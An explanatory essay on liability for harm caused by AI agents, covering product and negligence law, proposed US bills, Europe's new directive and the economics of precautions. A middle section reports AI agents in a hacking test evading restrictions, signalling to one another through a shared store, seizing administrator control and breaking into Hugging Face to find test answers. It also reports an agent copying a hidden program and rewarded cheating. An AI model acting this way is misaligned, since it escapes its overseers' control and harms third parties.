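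The same program that wrote 5 instead of 0.5 copies most doses correctly, so the subagent's error rate is part of its design. This makes it different from the pump with the cracked valve, although the two may look alike because the subagent usually gets the dose right. The patient would probably have to describe a better design.

The patient could fairly easily show that the vendor had a safer design available. Ordinary code could have copied the figure from the chart and left the language model to write the sentences around it, which would have been cheap and would have prevented the overdose. A claim against the model's developer is much harder. The patient's expert would have to show that training the model differently would have produced fewer such errors without making it much worse at other things. Training a second model to prove this would cost far more than the $1,000,000 at stake,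 so the expert would have to rely on comparisons with rival models. The developer could also argue that it sold a general-purpose component. Under the Restatement, the seller of a sound component is not usually liable for a dangerous product that another firm builds with it, unless the seller took a substantial part in building that product.

Patients have less to prove in California. Under Barker v. Lull Engineering, a 1978 case about a loader, once an injured person shows that a product's design caused the harm, the maker can be required to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

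All of this assumes that software is a product. In Garcia v. Character.AI, a court let a product claim proceed over a chatbot that had allegedly contributed to a child's suicide. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the claim was about the app's design, not the ideas it expressed. The ruling did not decide liability, and as of December 2025 no court had done so in the chatbot litigation, according to Drug & Device Law (2025), a blog by lawyers who defend manufacturers.

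The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for AI. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the bill would let a court infer a design defect without proof of a specific one if the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not solely the result of other causes. A tenfold overdose may well qualify. According to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, a deployer, such as the hospital, becomes liable if it substantially modifies an AI system or intentionally misuses it. Leaving out a check is neither, so the patient would still need ordinary negligence law to hold the hospital liable.

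### The doctor between the maker and the patient

Drug companies can usually meet their duty to warn by adequately warning the prescribing doctor instead of the patient. This is called the "learned intermediary" rule, after a federal appeals court's description of the doctor in a 1966 case about a drug that had damaged a patient's eyesight. The doctor knows the patient's history, decides whether the risk is worth taking and can explain it in ordinary language.

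Courts have made exceptions where those reasons do not apply. At a mass vaccination clinic, for example, no doctor weighs the risk for each person, so the vaccine's maker may have to make sure the warning reaches the people being vaccinated. In 1999, New Jersey's supreme court also declined to let a company rely fully on the rule after it advertised a contraceptive directly to women.

Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, decided by Washington's supreme court in 2017, concerned a surgical robot that a hospital owned and a surgeon operated. In 2008 the surgeon used the robot, Intuitive's da Vinci, to remove Fred Taylor's prostate. It was the surgeon's first robotic operation without an experienced colleague supervising. Intuitive advised new users to avoid patients with a body mass index above 30 or previous lower abdominal surgery. Taylor's index was 39, and he had already had abdominal surgery.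 He suffered serious complications, including a rectal tear.

Taylor settled with the surgeon, and a jury cleared Intuitive. Washington's supreme court ordered a new trial because the trial judge should have told the jury that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon. The hospital had bought the robot and decided which surgeons could use it. A surgeon who reads the manual can turn down an unsuitable patient, but only the hospital can require ten supervised operations instead of two. The court was interpreting Washington's product liability statute, so courts in other states need not follow the ruling.

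Suppose the vendor's subagent comes with a warning that it sometimes misplaces decimal points and that a person should check every dose. If the orchestrator selected the subagent, the warning may have reached only the orchestrator. The orchestrator can read the patient's chart, which is part of why a doctor is a good intermediary. But it has no duty to the patient and no licence to lose, and it may drop the warning when it summarises the subagent's output. The doctor never learned that the subagent existed, and the nurse saw only the finished instructions.

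Taylor suggests a better answer, which is that the vendor must warn the hospital. The hospital could then bar the subagent from handling doses or have its doses checked against the chart. This works if the hospital approves suppliers in advance. But if the orchestrator finds a new subagent in an online marketplace during a patient's discharge, nobody at the hospital has a chance to read the warning. A vendor that sells this way should expect its warnings to go unread and should make the subagent refuse work it cannot do safely. Similarly, under the Restatement's general rule for products, a warning does not excuse a maker that could reasonably have designed the danger out.

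### A test that reached a stranger

The best-documented harm by a developer's own agents occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack computer systems. No customer, vendor or doctor was involved. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had turned off safeguards that normally stop dangerous cyber activity, to measure the most the models could do. The agents were supposed to have no direct access to the internet, but they got around the restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to look for the answers to the test.

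In its later technical report, OpenAI gives a chronology that a lawyer for any victim would read closely:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training use a shared software store to leave messages for one another, and some reach the internet without permission. An internal team notices some of this. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the hacking test. The on-call staff advise that stopping it is not necessary. |
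| 5 July | After an outage and a second alert, staff find that agents have taken administrator-level control of the store. OpenAI takes it offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests with new restrictions. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's live systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it. |
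| 19–21 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents to the break-in, and it goes public. |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. OpenAI later found that agents had also downloaded four private code repositories. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, cites an investigation by the research group METR, which estimated that about 700 agents took part in the attack itself.

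Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside specialists and went to the police. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as strongly believing that "there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, and for the details of the hack so that others could study them. OpenAI shut down the research model that had done most of the damage and began adding isolation and monitoring.

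A nonprofit sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September, nearly seven weeks before the state sued. The nonprofit argued that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It wants the court to stop the agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says the case has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

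### Hacking without a hacker

If a person had done what these agents did, prosecutors would have had a straightforward case. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Some of its offences cover damage that the hacker caused recklessly or without meaning to, but the access must still be intentional.

OpenAI's staff intended the agents to attack test systems. Nobody has suggested that they wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face, and Delangue's statement would make it hard to persuade a jury that they wanted this. The agents' behaviour looks purposeful, but a company's intent normally has to come from someone who works for it. The decision to resume testing on 7 July might look reckless, but being reckless about what agents might do is different from intending them to enter somebody else's computer.

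Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee in September that criminal law had a place but that its intent requirement could limit it. He considered state tort law a workable basis for civil claims and also urged Congress to adopt strict liability. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that he would apply strict liability to serious injuries and deaths tied to an AI cyber incident. Ohm also suggested letting people sue developers and deployers under the hacking law when an agent commits the attack.

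Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is more pessimistic. He warned in remarks to Bloomberg that an agent might commit an act that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being held responsible under current law (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). This is most convincing for criminal law, since a civil negligence claim does not require intent.

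### What Hugging Face would have to prove

To claim negligence, Hugging Face would first have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, which could be the hardest part. Nobody was physically hurt, and the loss was mostly staff time, specialists' fees and rebuilt machines. Courts are reluctant to compensate strangers for purely financial losses. Hugging Face could reply that the agents had interfered with its property, or look for a breach of contract, since OpenAI was one of its customers. Ramakrishnan, in an article for the Yale Journal on Regulation, proposes changing the rule so that developers owe a duty to avoid economic and emotional harm when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing, which would clearly include breaking into a company's servers.

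Breach looks much easier to prove. OpenAI knew by 5 July that agents in this test had taken over part of the company's own infrastructure, and it restarted the tests two days later. The technical report concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the nonprofit's complaint goes further and alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok.

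In its defence, OpenAI can say that it blocked the route the agents had used in June, reported the flaw to the software's maker and tightened the agents' access before resuming. The agents then found a different flaw that nobody had known about. OpenAI also writes that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' messages to one another. But a careful company could have foreseen that the agents might find another flaw, even if it could not predict which one, because they were being tested on finding flaws and had just found one in the software meant to contain them.

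Causation should not be hard to prove, because the agents that reached the internet on 8 July were working on cyber tests, and keeping the tests off would almost certainly have prevented the attack. OpenAI could still argue for a smaller share of the loss, because the agents relied partly on weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems and on credentials that its users had left exposed.

Hugging Face would also want to use the safety measures OpenAI adopted afterwards as evidence. California does not allow evidence of later repairs to prove negligence, so that companies are not punished for fixing things. The state's supreme court has allowed such evidence in strict product liability cases since 1974. But product liability generally applies to products that a company sells or supplies, and the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI had not put on the market.

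The technical report would be more useful in a case about a product. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold in the hacking test. If a developer sold an agent without protections like these, an injured customer could cite them as an existing alternative design. The comparison is less damning for the July test, because OpenAI needed to measure the models without their safeguards, and the reasonable alternative there was better isolation.

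How a company trained its model may also affect its liability. One agent, asked to recreate a program it could not see, broke into the place where the program was stored and copied it. The training system rewarded the result, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found in its reviews that cheating became more common during the training runs behind the Hugging Face models. An expert could use this kind of evidence to argue that the danger came from how the company had built the model rather than from one unlucky answer.

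Most victims will not have a technical report written by the defendant. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes applying a malfunction rule from product liability to negligence cases. If a model does something closely analogous to a crime, or clearly falls short of the safety people can legitimately expect, the victim could reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The jury could still decide that the developer had been careful. The rule would probably help the discharged patient more than Hugging Face, because a misplaced decimal point comes with no history of ignored alerts to use as evidence.

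### What Washington has proposed

The attack made liability for agents a political issue. On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a proposed law called the AI Agent Accountability Act. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as introduced, but LaCasse wrote a day later that the senators planned to introduce it.

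A US senator's bill on AI agent liability would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to a Taiwanese news article, 葉's *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026). Under the bill, an operator would face civil and criminal liability for knowingly letting an agent recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would face both if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing this about agents it was testing for that ability, so the dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable.

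Hawley had described the plan as one about reckless design, but "should have known" is a negligence standard. That is a low standard for sending anyone to prison, and Murphy has said that executives could face jail. The wording makes more sense for the civil half of the bill. It also would not help the discharged patient, whose injury did not involve hacking.

Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October, Targeted News Service reports. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc says it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. If that description is right, both the patient and Hugging Face might have a claim. To defend itself, a developer would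 have to dispute that its agent caused the harm, because showing that it had tested the agent thoroughly would not be enough.

The White House prefers to rely on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". He was arguing against new rules, and under existing law creators who took reasonable care are often not liable, so his statement does not necessarily imply strict liability. An earlier federal framework, summarised in The Fulcrum, also advised Congress to avoid open-ended liability and not to hold developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools. The administration's new task force has told AI firms to report incidents and repair the harm, but this instruction does not give victims a right to sue.

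### Europe's new rules

Upcoming changes to European product liability law would help the patient a good deal. Directive 2024/2853 replaces rules from 1985, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A firm that develops a product for its own use can count as the manufacturer, so a hospital that built its own orchestrator might be liable alongside the vendor.

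An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts can consider how a system might change as it continues to learn.

The rules on evidence may matter more than this definition. Once the patient presents enough to make the claim plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

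- the company fails to disclose evidence that the court has ordered it to produce;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred;
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the missing element is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

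A subagent that returns ten times the dose in the chart is close to an obvious malfunction, and the patient might not need an expert on language models. One weakness of the disclosure duty is that it covers only evidence a company has, so a vendor that never logged its subagent's work has nothing to disclose. That vendor may still have broken separate European rules that require some high-risk AI systems to keep logs.

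Makers keep some defences, such as arguing that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although countries may exclude this defence in some circumstances. A developer might well try it for behaviour that surprised the whole field. Makers generally cannot escape liability for a defect that appeared later through an update they controlled. If several companies are liable for the same damage, their liability is joint and several, and no contract can limit their liability to the injured person.

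Hugging Face could not claim under the directive, because only individuals can, and only for injury, damage to private property or lost personal data. The European Commission withdrew a companion proposal in 2025 that would have helped victims prove fault in other AI cases.

| Approach | Who could be liable | For what | What the company could argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (proposed) | Developers and operators | Hacking by agents | A developer could argue that its safeguards were reasonable, or that it had no reason to know the agent could hack |
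| CLAIM Act (discussion draft) | Developers | Harm their agents cause | That something else caused the harm, but not that it took reasonable care |
| Existing American law (preferred by the White House) | Anyone negligent, and sellers of defective products | Mainly injury and property damage | That it was careful, or that its product was reasonably safe |
| EU directive (due in national law on 9 December) | Makers of products and components, and sometimes importers | Injury to individuals and damage to their private property or data | That the product was not defective, or that nobody could have discovered the defect |

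### Strict liability or negligence

Weil makes the fullest case for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), arguing that under negligence law, victims must identify a precaution that the developer should reasonably have taken. Nobody yet knows how to make an advanced model reliably safe, so a developer may take every recognised precaution and still release a dangerous one. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the resulting harm even if it had taken all those precautions.

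Weil thinks courts could hold developers strictly liable without a new statute, by treating the development of some advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* makes the same argument. People who use explosives are already liable for the damage they cause, however careful they are. An activity generally qualifies only if it carries a highly significant risk of physical harm even with reasonable care and is not in common use. A model that writes discharge letters for thousands of hospitals fits these criteria poorly. Running hundreds of agents with their hacking safeguards off comes much closer, although a court might hesitate to call stolen data physical harm.

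The usual argument for negligence is that it doesn't hold careful companies liable. Suppose the developer clearly warned the hospital that its model makes mistakes with numbers, and the hospital ignored the warning. Strict liability could still make the developer pay part of the damages, even though it knew nothing about this patient and the hospital could have prevented the overdose with a simple check.

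AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* argues that courts and state governments may lack the resources, knowledge and uniformity to set clear rules while safety practices are still changing. This argument is stronger against negligence than against strict liability, because under strict liability a court can focus on whether the model caused the harm without deciding, as it must under negligence, what a careful AI company would have done. Variation between states is a problem under either rule.

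Liability's effect on small developers is a more serious worry. Weil (2025) wrote *The Case for AI Liability* in reply to Kevin Frazier, who supported a federal moratorium on state AI rules partly because fragmented liability would disadvantage smaller developers. Under strict liability, a small company whose models cause little harm would owe little, and would spend less on lawyers arguing over whether it had been careful enough. But a single large award could put it out of business, while a big competitor could easily absorb the same award.

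One response is to limit strict liability to the largest developers, as in a model bill published by the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group. The bill would apply to companies building frontier models, the most advanced ones, and would leave existing claims in place. It would also cancel contracts that force others to indemnify those companies. In the earlier example, the hospital would no longer have to repay the developer's $375,000.

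Either rule is harder to apply to open models. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run a copy and remove the safeguards. The company cannot monitor or recall the copies. According to 葉, the security firm Mindgard got Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous information about attacks and biological weapons. If strict liability covered everything people did with altered copies, few companies would publish weights.

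That would have hurt Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in. The company first sent the attack logs to commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It finished the investigation with GLM-5.2, an open model running on its own machines.

Courts applying negligence can weigh these benefits, but they should not treat publication as harmless. A developer that cannot withdraw a model has more reason to test it before release. The European directive instead exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A company that builds that software into a product it sells is liable for the defects. Under this rule, a volunteer who published a dose-copying tool would owe the patient nothing, and the vendor that put the tool into its subagent would owe the full $1,000,000. The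 exemption is less certain for a company that gives away a model to attract paying customers.

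## How liability rules change design choices

A vendor that expects to owe $1,000,000 for an overdose has a stronger reason to prevent one than a vendor that expects to owe nothing. Rules about who pays after an injury therefore influence which safety features firms build. Economists have worked out much of how this happens for ordinary accidents, and most of the analysis is simple arithmetic.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

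In January 1944 a barge loaded with flour broke loose from a Manhattan pier and sank. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. To decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault, Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, treated leaving out a precaution as careless if it would have cost less than the expected loss it prevented, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the size of the loss. Hand thought that in a crowded wartime harbour the owner should have had somebody aboard during working hours.

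Suppose the developer of the discharge orchestrator can add a step that checks each dose against the chart, at a cost of $4 a run. The check would reduce the rate of $1,000,000 injuries from one in 100,000 runs to one in 500,000, cutting the expected loss from $10 a run to $2. It would save $8 a run and cost $4, so a careful developer would install it.

Hand's formula shows whether a precaution is worthwhile, but several parties may be able to take it. In 1970 the law professor Guido Calabresi proposed placing the loss on the party that can avoid it most cheaply, often called the cheapest cost avoider. If the hospital's software already holds the chart and could compare the doses for $1, the loss should fall on the hospital, and the developer should not spend its $4. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economics, points out that this idea assumes either party could prevent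 the accident alone. The idea gives no clear answer when two precautions work best together, as a dose check and an alert nurse might.

### What sharing the loss does to the developer

From here on, we assume that only the developer can add the check. If the law makes each firm pay a fixed share of every loss, however careful it was, and the developer's share is 30%, the check saves the developer only $2.40 a run and the other firms $5.60, so the developer leaves it out. Shavell shows that shared strict liability generally has this weakness. Each firm needs to face the whole loss to have the right incentive, and the firms cannot all do so when their shares add up to 100%.

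A negligence rule can do better, because a firm that took due care owes nothing. If the other firms were also careless, the developer pays 30% of the $10, or $3 a run, which is less than the $4 check, so it still leaves the check out. But if every other firm took due care, a developer that skips the check is the only party at fault and owes the whole $10, so it pays for the check. This result comes from *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (Landes and Posner, 1980).

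*Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts With Uncertainty* (Golding, 1982) sets out a proof that the firms will not settle into being careless together, provided courts set the standard of care correctly. When all the firms are careless, their shares add up to the entire loss, so at least one would save money by taking care. Suppose the hospital, which bears the other 70%, can add an alert for unusual doses that costs 50 cents a run and cuts the risk by 40%. Carelessness costs the hospital $7, so it adds the alert. The expected loss without the dose check falls to $6, but the developer would now bear all of it as the only careless firm, so it installs the check too.

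The argument depends on courts assigning no share of the loss to careful firms. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) shows that if a court does assign them a share, nobody pays it, so careless firms have too little incentive to take care.

How a liability rule affects design also depends on what the court can see. Golding found that the way courts divide a loss among careless firms matters more when the firms know things the court doesn't. A court can easily find out whether a system had a dose check, but it is much harder to tell whether the developer spent enough time training its model to copy numbers. Shavell gives the similar example of how often a driver looks in the mirror. Courts cannot include such behaviour in the standard of care, so a negligence rule gives people little reason to improve it. Strict liability avoids this problem because the developer pays for the injury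 whatever the court knows about its training.

Strict liability also affects how much people use the orchestrator. Under negligence, a developer that installs the check owes nothing for the remaining $2 in injuries per run, so its price need not cover them. A hospital that gains $5 from each run might pay $4 for the check, even though each run costs $6 once the injuries are included. Under strict liability, the price would rise by $2, and the hospital would stop using the orchestrator for those discharges.

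### Paying the developer to be careful

A contract could solve the problem of fixed shares. The hospital bears 70% of the loss, so the check would save it $5.60 a run. If it pays the developer an extra $3 a run for the check, the hospital gains $2.60 and the developer gains $1.40. Any payment between $1.60 and $5.60 would leave both better off. Shavell notes that parties who jointly cause harm choose the right precautions if they act together, because between them they bear the whole loss.

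The bargain fails if the hospital underestimates the risk. If it believes overdoses are a quarter as common as they really are, it values the check at $1.40 a run, which is less than the developer needs. Shavell makes a similar point about warranties, which look like poor value to buyers who think a product is safer than it is. The hospital may also refuse to pay if it cannot tell whether the check is running. When an orchestrator recruits a subagent during a discharge, nobody has time to negotiate.

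More fundamentally, the firms bargain only over losses they expect to pay. If injured patients recover half of what they lose, because some never sue and others settle for less than their losses, the check saves the two firms a combined $4, exactly what it costs. The firms therefore gain nothing by installing it, even though it would spare patients substantial losses.

### Firms that cannot pay

A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it owes. According to *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000.

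Suppose the developer is solely liable for the overdose but has only $300,000. The dose check then saves it $2.40 a run, the same as if it owed 30% of the loss and could pay that share. Under strict liability, the developer would need at least $500,000 in assets for the check to pay for itself. Under negligence it would need $400,000, because the check removes its liability instead of making it less likely. Shavell finds that, for this reason, negligence generally preserves the incentive to take care at lower levels of assets.

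Poor firms also have little reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. Lawmakers can make insurance compulsory, which works well if the insurer can see whether the check is installed. The insurer could charge $10 a run without the check and $2 with it, and the developer would spend $4 on the check to save $8. But if the insurer can't see whether the check is installed, the developer pays the same premium either way and no longer has even its own $300,000 at risk, so it has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance.

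The other remedies have drawbacks too. A minimum asset requirement ensures firms have something to lose, but Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that it may shut out firms that ought to be in business. A small vendor might easily afford expected losses of $10 a run without having $1,000,000 in the bank. A tax equal to the expected loss would suit such a vendor better, but the government would have to know the odds of an overdose to set it.

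Making the hospital liable for its vendor is probably the most practical remedy here, though it would mean more defendants and longer lawsuits. Kornhauser and Revesz also describe a "domino" effect, in which one firm's insolvency leads its partner to act as if it were insolvent too. A developer with modest assets might neglect its own precautions if the vendor's debts alone would bankrupt it. This is less likely with a large hospital group than with a start-up.

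### Harms that nobody traces

Some overdoses would never lead to a lawsuit, because a family might blame a patient's decline on old age. If patients trace only one injury in four to its cause, the check saves a fully liable developer $2 a run, which is less than the check costs, so the developer leaves it out.

The standard remedy is to multiply the damages in the cases that come to light. If one case in four comes to light, a developer that pays $4,000,000 each time has the same incentive as one that pays $1,000,000 every time harm occurs. Shavell thinks this suits a firm that dumps toxic waste at night but not one whose accidents everybody notices. The remedy requires a court to estimate how many injuries nobody noticed. If the court assumed one in ten instead, it would award $10,000,000 and could frighten developers away from useful products. Larger awards also bankrupt more firms, so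 the remedy stops working for developers that were already short of money.

Sometimes nobody can tell which agent caused a known injury. Suppose three vendors' subagents edited the medicine list and the log does not show which one changed the dose. If each is equally likely to have done it, the case against each vendor falls short of the usual "more likely than not" standard, and all three can expect to owe nothing. Courts have sometimes made each defendant pay in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm, which here would be a third of the loss. That restores the incentive to be careful if the court knows how risky each product is. If the court uses market share instead, a careful vendor pays as much as a careless one of the same size.

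### Rewards for having less control

Judges in the surgical cases asked who had the right to control the work, and hospitals are liable only for dangers they knew about or should have known about. A developer's lawyers could draw the awkward conclusion that the developer may be safer from liability if it can't control or know very much.

Suppose the developer could build a remote stop that lets it pause suspicious runs. The stop costs $1 a run and reduces the expected loss from $10 to $7, for a net saving of $2. Without the stop, a jury would regard the developer as a distant supplier and assign it 10% of the fault, or $1 a run. With the stop, the patient's lawyer can argue that the developer could have prevented the injury, and the jury assigns the developer 40%. The developer then pays $2.80 in damages and $1 for the stop, which is $2.80 a run more than it would pay without the stop.

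Logs create a similar problem, since a vendor that keeps none leaves the patient with less evidence to use against it. But most customers want to be able to stop an agent and find out what it did, which gives vendors a reason to offer both features. Most agent products already include a way to stop the agent, so fear of liability has evidently not kept most firms from adding one. Liability is a bigger concern for features that mainly protect people other than the buyer.

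Courts could reduce the problem by judging a firm by the control it could reasonably have had, instead of the control it chose to have. The developer without a stop mechanism would then be liable for leaving it out. Courts could also reduce the problem by counting a missing log against the vendor that should have kept it.

Under this remedy, judges and juries must decide which controls were feasible, and after an injury almost any control looks obvious. The remedy also encourages firms to monitor and store more than they need. A developer that links every request in a patient's discharge can stop more errors, but it then holds a detailed medical history that someone might steal. Alternatively, the law could hold one party, such as the hospital, liable for the patient's care regardless of how much control it kept. That party could not escape liability by avoiding oversight, but it would sometimes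 pay for errors it could not have prevented.

### Which firm should add which feature

The party that can add a safety feature at the lowest cost is often the one that already has the necessary information, and that party differs from feature to feature.

| Feature | Who can add it most cheaply | Where the incentive is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | The owner of the database or records system, by offering narrow permissions, and the deployer, by choosing them | The system's owner, if it owes nothing to its customers' customers |
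| Confirmation before irreversible acts | The deployer, which knows what it cannot undo | A deployer that can blame whoever clicked "approve" |
| Logs | Whoever runs the orchestrator, with each supplier recording its own part | A supplier that expects its log to be embarrassing |
| Shutdown | The deployer for one agent, and the developer for a fault in a model that many customers share | A developer that would take on more of the fault by having a stop |
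| Checks between agents | The deployer or the orchestrator's maker, if it has the original record | A subagent's vendor with few assets |

Limiting an agent's permissions usually prevents the most harm for the least effort. Using a narrower token would have taken PocketOS almost no effort, but a customer can use one only if the cloud provider offers it. It makes more sense for one provider to build narrow tokens than for thousands of customers to invent substitutes. A rule that placed the whole loss on the customer would give the provider little reason to build them, unless customers began to choose providers that did.

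Confirmation is more expensive because it uses somebody's time. If a doctor's approval costs $1 and prevents $8 of expected harm from a wrong injection, it easily passes Hand's test. But if an agent books the wrong appointment once in 1,000 runs and each mistake costs $50 to fix, approval would save at most 5 cents per run, so it isn't worth requesting. The deployer is in the best position to decide which actions need approval, as long as courts don't let it shift the blame to the doctor.

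Checks between agents are easiest where the correct answer is already on record. The hospital can compare a dose with the patient's chart, while the vendor may have only the part of the chart that the orchestrator sent. A check by another language model is less reliable if both models tend to make the same mistakes. Hospitals and vendors can divide the checks by contract, but a firm that skips its share should also stand to lose enough money that it has a reason to do them.

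Access to a platform can be an incentive for firms with little money. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models a user who wants an agent to operate an account on somebody else's platform. If the platform can ban any agent, the user and the agent's provider invest too little, because the platform could shut them out after they have paid for the work. If users can bring any agent, the provider invests too little in safety, because much of the benefit goes to other people. Zhang and Xu propose that platforms admit agents that meet a standard, including limited scope, a way for the user to withdraw permission, and auditable records.

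A hospital's records system could work this way. A vendor with only $50,000 might not be deterred by a $1,000,000 judgment, but it would care if no hospital let its subagent in. Somebody would have to write and update the standard, though, and a platform might use it to keep out competitors. Zhang and Xu's simulations illustrate how the model works and do not estimate the effect on any real platform.

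### Harms too large for a court to compensate

Liability after the event stops working if the harm is larger than anyone can pay for or, in the worst cases, if no court is left to award damages. In an article for Noema, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance, so the company has no financial reason to prevent even greater harm.

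Weil proposes using punitive damages in smaller cases to make developers pay for the risk of harms too large for anyone to compensate, before those harms happen. Courts normally add punitive damages to compensation to punish especially bad conduct. Weil would instead award them when an AI system causes an injury that the company can pay for and that is related to one of these larger risks. Under the approach in Weil's companion piece, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, developers should expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

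Suppose that releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion more than the developer could pay. The developer's calculations then leave out $1 million of expected harm. Suppose the release also carries a 1% chance of a related accident costing $10 million. If the court adds $100 million in punitive damages for the smaller accident, the developer's expected liability rises by the missing $1 million. A lawyer might try this argument in a case like the break-in at Hugging Face, since agents that escape from a test could also escape in more dangerous circumstances.

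Under current American law, punitive damages require malicious or reckless conduct, and no precedent bases them on harm that never happened, as Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. Courts could not easily change this for AI alone, so Weil thinks the change is more likely to come from legislation.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) objects that such awards might violate the constitutional right to due process, that related accidents may be hard to find, and that courts would estimate the connection inconsistently. Trout also doubts that developers would learn much from the awards, and suspects they might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety work. The objection about inconsistent estimates seems especially strong. In the example above, raising the estimated chance of disaster from one in a million to one in 100,000 would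 raise the punitive damages from $100 million to $1 billion, and a jury would have almost no basis for choosing between the two estimates.

Developers could also learn to avoid the small accidents without reducing the large risk. To address this, Weil would award punitive damages only if the cheapest ways to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the larger one. This rule helps with an agent that keeps escaping from its test environment, but not with a disaster that gives no warning, and Weil accepts that liability works badly if such warnings are rare. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil also concedes that liability cannot sensibly make a leading lab pay for harm that results when its progress leads competitors to rush.

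Trout would replace the punitive damages with a compulsory government scheme in which developers of the largest models pay a fee for each training run, based on the estimated risk of various disasters. The estimates would come from surveys of experts, including the developers, with payments designed to reward honest answers. Developers would pay for the risk without a smaller accident having to happen first. But the experts would be guessing about events that have never occurred, and developers would have a reason to guess low. Trout suggests leaving out a developer's own answers when setting its fee, and accepts that the survey method needs more testing.

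Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung regard tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate advanced AI properly. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability makes developers pay for the risks they impose on others. Weil's case is persuasive for harms such as an overdose or a break-in, after which the developer will still exist and be able to pay. For a disaster that comes without warning, a regulator that can block a release has a clear advantage, although it would have to rely on the same poor estimates of the risk.

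## What malpractice law and insurance did for patient safety

Economists predict that doctors who face more liability will injure fewer patients. American states have changed their malpractice laws many times since the 1970s, and hospitals keep detailed records of what happens to patients, so researchers can test this prediction. Most have found that the threat of a lawsuit made little difference to safety. Anaesthesia became much safer over the same period, partly because doctors read insurers' claims files to find out what was going wrong.

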